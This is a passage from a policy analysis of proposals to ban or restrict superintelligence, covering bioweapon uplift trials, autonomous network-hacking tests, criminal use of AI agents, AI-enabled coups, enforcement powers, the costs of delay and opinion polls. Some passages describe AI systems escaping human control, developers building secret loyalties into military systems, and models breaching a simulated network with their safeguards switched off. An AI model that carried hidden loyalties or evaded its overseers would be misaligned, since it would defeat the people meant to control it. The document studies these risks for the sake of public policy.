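Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, this comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong's team pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

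Later work is less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger benefit.

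AI already helps novices much more with biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Novices would still have to do the physical work, but *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

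None of this establishes how likely an attack is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. The 2025 trial makes a benefit that large unlikely for the models it tested.

The companies' own assessments have also become less reassuring. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to make new ones. Reviewers at MCNAIR point out that this judgment rests mostly on the model's failure to give expert-level ideas and sound strategic advice in exercises with people. A later model might not have these weaknesses.

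Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with it while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and thinks the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from its weakest models.

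A tools-only rule would have prevented none of these uses. The trial's participants and the scientists got advice, analysis or text from a model and did the laboratory work themselves. Limiting who can ask a model for this kind of help would do more to prevent them, and Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Aguirre's stricter tier for expert virology systems follows the same logic.

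Narrow models can also be dangerous. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that a drug-discovery program, run in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That program was narrow and passive, close to the kind of AI the proposals are meant to encourage. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, and at that stage controls on ingredients and laboratories might be more useful than any rule about AI. According to the article, many scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

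### Hacking by agents

Limits on autonomy should matter more in hacking, because software can carry out the whole attack. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute, part of the British government, had reviewed the network's security and not deliberately left a way in.

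GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

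The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company, but they do show rapid progress. Earlier in 2026 the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an older 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the most difficult category. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

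The institute tested Astra as a general, capable and autonomous agent, and a tools-only rule could have kept it from customers in that form. Criminals already use weaker models this way. Anthropic reports that a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

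Requiring a person to approve each step protects victims much less when that person is the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 commands and the attacker spends 20 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take about 11 hours, which would inconvenience the attacker but hardly deter them. They would, however, make it hard for one person to run fifty attacks at once.

A model that can't act can still write malware. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Limits on autonomy would therefore reduce the number of attacks a small group could carry out more than they would reduce the skill available to it. Criminals could also avoid the limits by putting an open-weight model into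 attack software that anyone can download.

### Scams, lost jobs and persuasion

Impersonation is a similar case. Without agents, a fraudster couldn't leave software to hold thousands of conversations unattended, but could still fake a relative's voice for one call. Aguirre would restrict AI that impersonates people, make developers liable for it, and have AI-generated content labeled so that people can trace its source.

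Aguirre expects AI to displace a great many workers even without AGI, though over years and with fewer jobs disappearing entirely. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines can replace the workers altogether. On this view, stopping short of AGI could preserve the higher wages. But a tool that lets one accountant do the work of ten still eliminates nine jobs unless demand for accounting grows. Aguirre therefore thinks some form of basic income or shared ownership of assets will probably be necessary.

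Limiting autonomy would help least against manipulation. A program that generates videos to hold one person's attention can be narrow, and it only needs to choose the next video. Aguirre admits that society's failure to control social media "does not bode well". He suggests privacy laws and AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to a client, to put their users' interests ahead of those of the company that supplied them.

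### A few people with obedient systems

Reliable tools could also help a small group take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who may refuse. AI that could do their work would weaken this check. A head of state could replace staff with systems loyal only to the leader, or a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys. A few people might also keep the most capable models for themselves.

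Better control of AI doesn't prevent its owner from using it to seize power, and could make that danger worse. A system that always does what its owner wants is less likely to escape, but it is also more useful to an owner who is planning a coup.

Aguirre's main answer is to avoid building AGI, because it could replace whole groups of people. He doesn't think publishing models would spread power enough to justify the risks, and notes that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He would prefer governments under democratic oversight, or nonprofits like Mozilla, to develop some AI for the public. He also suggests that companies could pay the people whose data they use, and that governments could put taxes from AI companies into a public fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to citizens.

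The payments and the fund would spread wealth, but they wouldn't necessarily give citizens control over the systems. Public development could increase the danger if the government were the threat, so a nonprofit with several independent funders might be safer. The duty of loyalty has a similar drawback, because assistants would owe it to every user, including a general planning a coup. Aguirre would limit what assistants can do according to the risk, and the law would presumably need an exception to the duty, like the rule that forbids lawyers to help their clients commit crimes.

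### The power to enforce a ban

A state that enforced these limits would also gain power. It would know where the AI chips were, decide who got a licence and, under MIRI's draft, track certain researchers. An authoritarian government could refuse computing power to an opposition newspaper or accuse a critic of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their plan in this way, but think the present course is much more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". To limit abuse, they propose sharing control among countries, defining the authorities' powers narrowly and making the authorities' work transparent. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts some research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

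The comparison with a private superintelligence is persuasive to people who expect one soon, but to others, the plan creates new state powers to prevent something that may never happen. Pointing to existing surveillance also offers little reassurance, since many people already object to it.

Shared control would make it harder for one country to use the treaty as cover for a secret AI project, but it would do less for that country's own citizens. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be looking for forbidden training runs, and would have no duty to help an American newspaper that had lost its access. Independent courts and a right of appeal would help more in such a case, but citizens of an authoritarian state could not rely on either.

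At first the monitoring would affect few people directly, but it would have to reach more of them as training became cheaper.

### Would an autocrat still need people?

Limits on autonomy should make it harder to seize or hold power, because people would still have to carry out orders, and they could refuse, resign or warn the public. But a tool can greatly reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

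Suppose a government wants to read the messages of 50 million people who each send 20 a day. If one official can read 1,000 messages a day, the government needs a million officials. With a model that flags one message in 100,000, it would need only ten officials to read the 10,000 flagged each day. The government would still need police to arrest anyone, but a limit on autonomy wouldn't affect the model, because it takes no action.

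Narrow autonomous weapons could replace some of the people who use force. Anthropic reports that a team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Such a drone is autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre's three-property test might allow it. A tools-only policy would need a separate restriction on autonomous weapons.

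General agents can replace technical staff too. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons, with one copy writing code and another reviewing it. Its test of a guided rocket apparently failed, but the group didn't have to recruit engineers who might have refused or told others about the work. Requiring a licence for general agents would make this harder, at least for groups without access to a capable open-weight model.

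A government can also exempt itself from the limits. If it denied general agents to companies and citizens but kept them for its army and police, the policy would strengthen a would-be autocrat. To prevent this, the limits would have to bind the government too, and someone outside its control would have to be able to check that it complied. Foreign inspectors could help check large new training runs, but they would be less useful for agents that already exist, which MIRI's draft would let governments keep using.

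## Would the restriction be permanent, and what would waiting cost?

The longer a ban lasts, the longer governments keep the powers they need to enforce it and people go without whatever better AI might have given them. Supporters usually describe the ban as temporary, but most tie its end to conditions instead of a date, and it isn't obvious that anyone could meet them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

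The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

In a short introduction, the institute welcomes AI tools and describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans on most cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but ran a business badly might be a superintelligence under the press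 release's definition but not the Statement's.

Besides Hinton and Bengio, the first signatories included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. The latest figure on its website is 134,015, but the site already showed that number in February 2026, so it may be out of date.

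Signatories disagree about whether they signed a call for a ban. One of them, a scientist writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the institute had requested in 2023. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Either description could prove accurate, depending on how hard the two conditions are to meet.

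### Who would certify a consensus?

The Statement doesn't name a body that would decide when scientists agree. A survey would be the simplest method. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. If "broad consensus" meant that nine in ten researchers put the chance below 10%, that 38% would have to fall to 10% or less. Even then, most people would think the remaining risk far too high for any other technology.

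The result would also depend on whom the survey included. Researchers at the leading companies know the systems best, but many of them would make a lot of money if the ban ended. A panel of independent experts would avoid that problem, but if it had to be unanimous, its most pessimistic member could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

Public support could be even harder to obtain. In a poll that the institute published with the Statement, 64% of US adults wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, so many people might follow the scientists. But people can have reasons to oppose a technology that experts consider safe. Most scientists regard approved genetically modified crops as safe to eat, but many countries restrict them. A superintelligence that obeyed every instruction could still take people's jobs. It is also unclear which public has to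 agree. Americans might consent to something that would affect everyone else just as much, and some governments could announce strong public support without consulting their citizens.

One reader of Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. Aircraft and medicines have to satisfy regulators, but nobody delayed the car or the mobile phone until scientists and the public had both approved. There is no precedent for applying the conditions, though they may still be reasonable for something that might kill everyone.

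### Dean Ball's objection

The best-known critic of the Statement is Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He objects mostly to the clause that makes the ban temporary. According to Mowshowitz, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought the organisers had added the conditions for lifting the ban to win over people like Ball.

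In the November 2025 debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Liron Shapira, Ball argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and study it in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe, because speculation isn't enough. Under a ban, only a specially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, could do that. Ball considers it dangerous in itself for such a group to have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

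He also doubts that anyone can write the ban. He asked the audience to imagine an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and programs and reasons about law better than anyone. A statute would probably forbid it, although it didn't seem inherently dangerous to him. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030.

The mathematical part of that guess already looks too cautious. It is less clear that the system would be harmless, because OpenAI's 2026 models are also very good at breaking into computer networks. Ball could reply that testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and that society can protect itself in other ways. He prefers controls on physical bottlenecks, such as the companies that make DNA to order.

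Max Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to convince independent experts that their products won't cause them. He compared this to drug regulation in the US, where companies must measure every side effect and experts weigh the harms against the benefits, without a special rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs.

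This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but it changes the proposal. Ball said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark largely agreed. Under such a system, one company could end the prohibition for its own product by satisfying one regulator, without scientific consensus or public support. Tegmark's version would therefore be much easier to lift than the one he signed.

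Ball also objected to licensing. Aviation rules, he pointed out, require a manufacturer to show specific things about a plane's parts, such as that a turbine blade meets a chemical standard, rather than to prove that the plane won't crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent requirements would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expects other interests to capture the regulator. He thinks people will use an approval process to block models that threaten their jobs if they can, so a safety rule could last long after researchers had solved the safety problem.

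Other defenders of the Statement think it is too early for this argument. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball that people can usefully agree on a goal before working out the details. Tegmark said that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. He seems right, since a legislature can define "child" by setting an age.

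### How the other plans would end

| Text | What would end the restriction | What could make it last indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support | A pessimistic minority of scientists, or a hostile public |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only repeal by Congress | It is permanent by design |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 20 years of safety, in which researchers develop a science of controllable AI | The science may not be ready after 20 years |
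| MIRI draft | Proven methods of alignment, and controls on misuse and proliferation | Alignment may be too difficult, or governments may add conditions |
| Aguirre | A deliberate choice by humanity as a whole | Governments may never agree on how to choose |

Sanders and Casar attach no condition to their ban on superintelligence, which makes their version the simplest to understand. It would be permanent unless supporters of superintelligence won a vote in Congress to repeal it.

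ControlAI aims for the first stage of its plan to hold for 20 years. If researchers still couldn't control such systems by then, ControlAI would presumably want the prohibition to continue.

Scher and colleagues are more specific about what must happen first. They suggest that governments wait until the field of alignment, which tries to make an AI's goals match what people want, has solved problems successfully for years. They also want an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project would then develop the technology cautiously. World leaders might also insist on solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Both additions are sensible, but a ban that had to wait for a solution to unemployment could last a very long time.

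Some proponents of a long halt concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They still want to be able to wait for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and an agreement designed for a long halt can end early.

Some people at AI companies expect a short pause to be enough because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt it because the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Those systems would also have to be trustworthy, or people would need a way to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones. These are good reasons not to rely on the idea, but the MIRI draft would stop anyone from training the new models that might help, so its supporters have to expect human researchers to make the necessary progress mostly with existing AI.

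Ball's objection also applies to this plan. Success with today's models wouldn't show that the same methods work on a much more capable one, so someone would eventually have to build the more capable one to find out. Scher and colleagues give that job to the monitored global project, which closely resembles the monopoly Ball fears. They would accept that danger because they think uncontrolled competition is worse.

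Aguirre leaves the decision most open. He writes that humanity might one day choose to build a controllable form of AGI, or even decide that machines would run the world better. He asks for deep scientific understanding and a meaningful global discussion that includes everyone first, but doesn't propose a procedure for deciding. A vote of governments would exclude the citizens of dictatorships, and no one has ever held a worldwide referendum.

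### What people could have without AGI

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by waiting, because tools can provide almost everything they want from AI and they have hardly begun to use existing systems. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Aguirre adds that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who need better instruments more than they need replacements. A developer could use half its permitted computation on a general model and the other half on training that model to superhuman ability in one field.

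Medicine provides his best evidence. AlphaFold is one example, but a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women measured a benefit to patients more directly. The AI in the trial was used only for breast screening, and radiologists remained in charge. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

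It is harder to see how narrow tools alone could have produced the mathematical results of 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The LessWrong user djbinder found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months. The previous record was four in a year, a pace at which these 32 would have taken eight years.

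These results needed great intelligence and, as far as anyone can tell, generality, but little autonomy. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. People could have obtained the same proofs from an oracle that only answers questions. Mathematics also suits an oracle unusually well, because a reader can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

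OpenAI's protein designs are weaker evidence against Aguirre than they first appear. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) showed that the company's general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to all five intended targets, and UA.News put the share of designs that bound at about 11%. But specialised biology models usually do this work, and here they helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result doesn't show that protein design needs a general model. The model needed some autonomy to work through many steps with code, but it could have done this on a sealed-off computer.

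| Benefit | Did it need autonomy? | Did it need generality? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | No | No |
| Breast cancer screening | No | No |
| Self-driving cars | Yes | Not in principle |
| Mathematical proofs of 2026 | Very little | Apparently |
| OpenAI's protein designs | Some, inside a computer | Probably not |
| Software that agents write and test | Yes | Largely |

Only the agents that write software clearly needed both generality and autonomy. Removing autonomy from the most capable general models could therefore keep most of the benefits in the table. Allowing only narrow systems would lose the mathematics as well as the software agents.

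The written proposals are stricter than this comparison suggests. Aguirre's definition of autonomy covers models that people can easily turn into agents. That probably includes the model that wrote the proofs, so OpenAI would have needed his most demanding licence to train it. MIRI's limit on computation would almost certainly have prevented OpenAI from training that model at all. Under that limit, the world would still have had AlphaFold and the screening program, but not most of what AI did for mathematics in 2026.

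### Deaths during the delay

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that better medicine might one day prevent or postpone. If a superintelligence could find the treatments years sooner, even a ban that worked perfectly would lead to deaths that could have been avoided. Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that new treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society, and that people equipped with AI tools deserve a chance to solve the problem first.

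He also claims that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits later, whereas if it rushes and fails, nobody will. This seems persuasive for a wait of a few years. But over 20 years, at the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die, or 15% of the world's population, so "almost everyone" would be an overstatement.

On the other hand, a superintelligence wouldn't cure everyone immediately. Somebody would still have to test each new drug on patients, manufacture it and deliver it, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however capable the AI is. A short delay would therefore probably cause far fewer deaths than the total that occur during it.

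Tegmark thinks there is little to gain from rushing to build superintelligence in three years if people could have it safely in 20. He expects self-driving cars alone to save more than a million lives a year soon. That would be an enormous achievement for a tool, though it would prevent less than 2% of all annual deaths.

### A jump when the ban ends

Waiting could also make superintelligence more dangerous when it eventually arrives. If a ban limits training but factories keep making chips, unused computing capacity builds up, which critics of pauses call an "overhang". When the ban ends, developers could immediately train much larger models, before anyone had the chance to learn from models of intermediate size.

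Epoch AI's figures put the latest yearly growth in the world's computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If that continued through a ban of five years, capacity would grow by a factor of

$$2.6^{5}\approx 119.$$

A company that had used a given share of the world's chips to train a model at Aguirre's cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP could then use the same share to train one at about $10^{29}$ FLOP in the same time. The jump would be larger if researchers had kept developing better algorithms without being able to use them at full scale.

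Something similar may already have happened on a small scale, if gw is right that OpenAI's sudden pretraining progress in 2026 came from a backlog of research and hardware.

How much AI capabilities would jump when a restriction ended depends on the plan. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, although they would still need many to serve customers. MIRI's draft restricts research into better chips and training methods, so fewer unused advances would build up. Aguirre would let companies use better algorithms as they appeared, so mainly hardware would accumulate.

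Governments could also lift a cap gradually. If they tripled it every six months, developers would need five steps, or two and a half years, to make use of a 119-fold increase, and inspectors could test the new models at each step. The jump is therefore a fairly weak objection to a ban that ends as planned. It is a much better objection to a ban that collapses, because a government that has just left a treaty won't raise its limits in careful steps. Such a collapse could start the kind of race the ban was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build a superintelligence themselves.

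### How the answer depends on the risk

A small calculation shows why people who agree about the benefits can disagree about waiting. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent $m=30$ million deaths a year, about half of the total, and that tools would prevent a share $s$ of those deaths anyway. Building it now carries a probability $p_0$ of killing all $N=8$ billion people. After a wait of $T$ years, the probability is $p_1$. Waiting then saves more lives than it costs if

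$$N(p_0-p_1)>T\,m\,(1-s).$$

The table gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the wait.

| Share of those deaths that tools would prevent | 5-year wait | 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |
| Half | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Nine tenths | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a 20-year wait would halve the risk, someone who puts the initial risk at 20% should accept the wait even if tools prevented none of these deaths, because the risk would fall by 10 points. At 10%, the figure that Scher and colleagues use, the wait is worth accepting only if tools would prevent at least a third of the deaths. At 2%, tools would have to prevent about 87%. If a jump at the end kept $p_1$ as high as $p_0$, the wait would have no benefit at any of these starting risks.

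The same numbers count against a permanent ban. At a risk of 10%, a ban that removed the danger completely would save 800 million lives in expectation. The deaths that superintelligence would have prevented would exceed that after about 27 years if tools prevented none of them, or 53 years if tools prevented half. A supporter of a permanent ban needs to believe that the risk is much higher, that tools will prevent most of these deaths, or that superintelligence would be bad for people even if it were safe.

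Some of the assumptions favor moving quickly. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would prevent deaths immediately, and it counts the death of an 85-year-old the same as that of a child, although people killed in an extinction would lose far more years of life on average than people who die during a wait. Extreme life extension would strengthen the case for speed, since each person who died during the wait might then lose centuries of life.

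The largest omission is everyone who would be born only if humanity avoids extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts those future people fully, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On that view, almost any wait that makes superintelligence safer is justified. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, especially someone who is already ill, could accept the same estimate of the risk and reasonably want a much shorter wait.

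## Who supports these proposals, and who opposes them?

Most Americans say they don't want companies to rush to build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, which the institute commissioned and which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In it, 64% thought that companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should do so only once it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

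The institute describes the 5% as the supporters of the status quo, which exaggerates the gap. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's own report, found that 16% accepted development under current conditions. That includes people who thought companies should develop the technology through normal business processes, which is roughly what they were doing. The 64% also includes two groups who want different laws. About 30% of adults would permanently ban superhuman AI, as the Sanders-Casar bill proposes. The other 34% would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, which is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence.

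Before answering, respondents read that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

The same survey comes close to testing support for Aguirre's criterion. It described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals independently and match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, which is nearly his combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. 57% of respondents opposed developing it under current conditions, but 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to build it.

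### How wording changes the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of options, and it published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
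| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Some of these people may have thought mandatory standards would be enough, because the standards described in the survey included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. The institute recruited its sample from people who had signed up for online panels, so the exact figures are less reliable than the differences between the questions.

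Several other polls asked about stopping or slowing AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe two polls run by university polling centres. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal, as reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a new survey by Bryson Gillette. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers an earlier poll.

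| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders-Casar proposal | 68% in favour |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
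| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | What AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Data for Progress found 68% support for the Sanders-Casar proposal, but it published the poll two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so the figure measures support for the idea rather than the bill itself. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative, fewer than a third of respondents chose to stop AI development. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public seems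 firmly in favour of strict regulation, but seems to support a ban mainly when the alternative is to do nothing.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents. This result is less favorable to supporters of a tools-only policy, because limits on autonomy do less to prevent misuse by people than to prevent harm by autonomous agents.

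It is harder to tell how much voters care. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, such as the cost of living, to answer this question. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

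People may react more strongly to a data centre planned nearby than to superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults oppose new data centres in their area, up 12 points from last spring, while their broader views of AI have stayed stable.

### The campaigns

In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners write policies against superintelligence and the abilities that could lead to it. The policies are mostly the bans and licences proposed in *A Narrow Path*. The campaigners then brief legislators, civil servants, journalists and others in the democratic process, and ask them to take a position. In less than three months, a pilot campaign in Britain won the public support of more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed.

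Support in Parliament has grown since then. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that scores of parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill, which ControlAI drafted. The September figure, about 5% of the members of the two houses, is the better measure of support for a ban, because a legislator can want regulation without wanting a ban.

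The British government replied that a ban was not the right approach, but it doesn't seem to have settled on another. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, writes that the government wants to lead on AI regulation but is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

ControlAI has also drafted a bill for the United States and is trying to repeat its British campaign there.

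The Future of Life Institute relies more on open letters, polls and model laws. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a different problem, harm from AI companions, through a reporting form and a training course for crisis counsellors. The institute also funds other organisations, including the publisher of the newsletter Transformer, which disclosed the connection in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

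Roll Call shows Sanders speaking on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attended a conference that week alongside Republicans such as Steve Bannon, probably the same one. The event brought left and right together in public, but both legislators who unveiled the bill eight days later were progressives.

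### The reception of the Sanders-Casar bill

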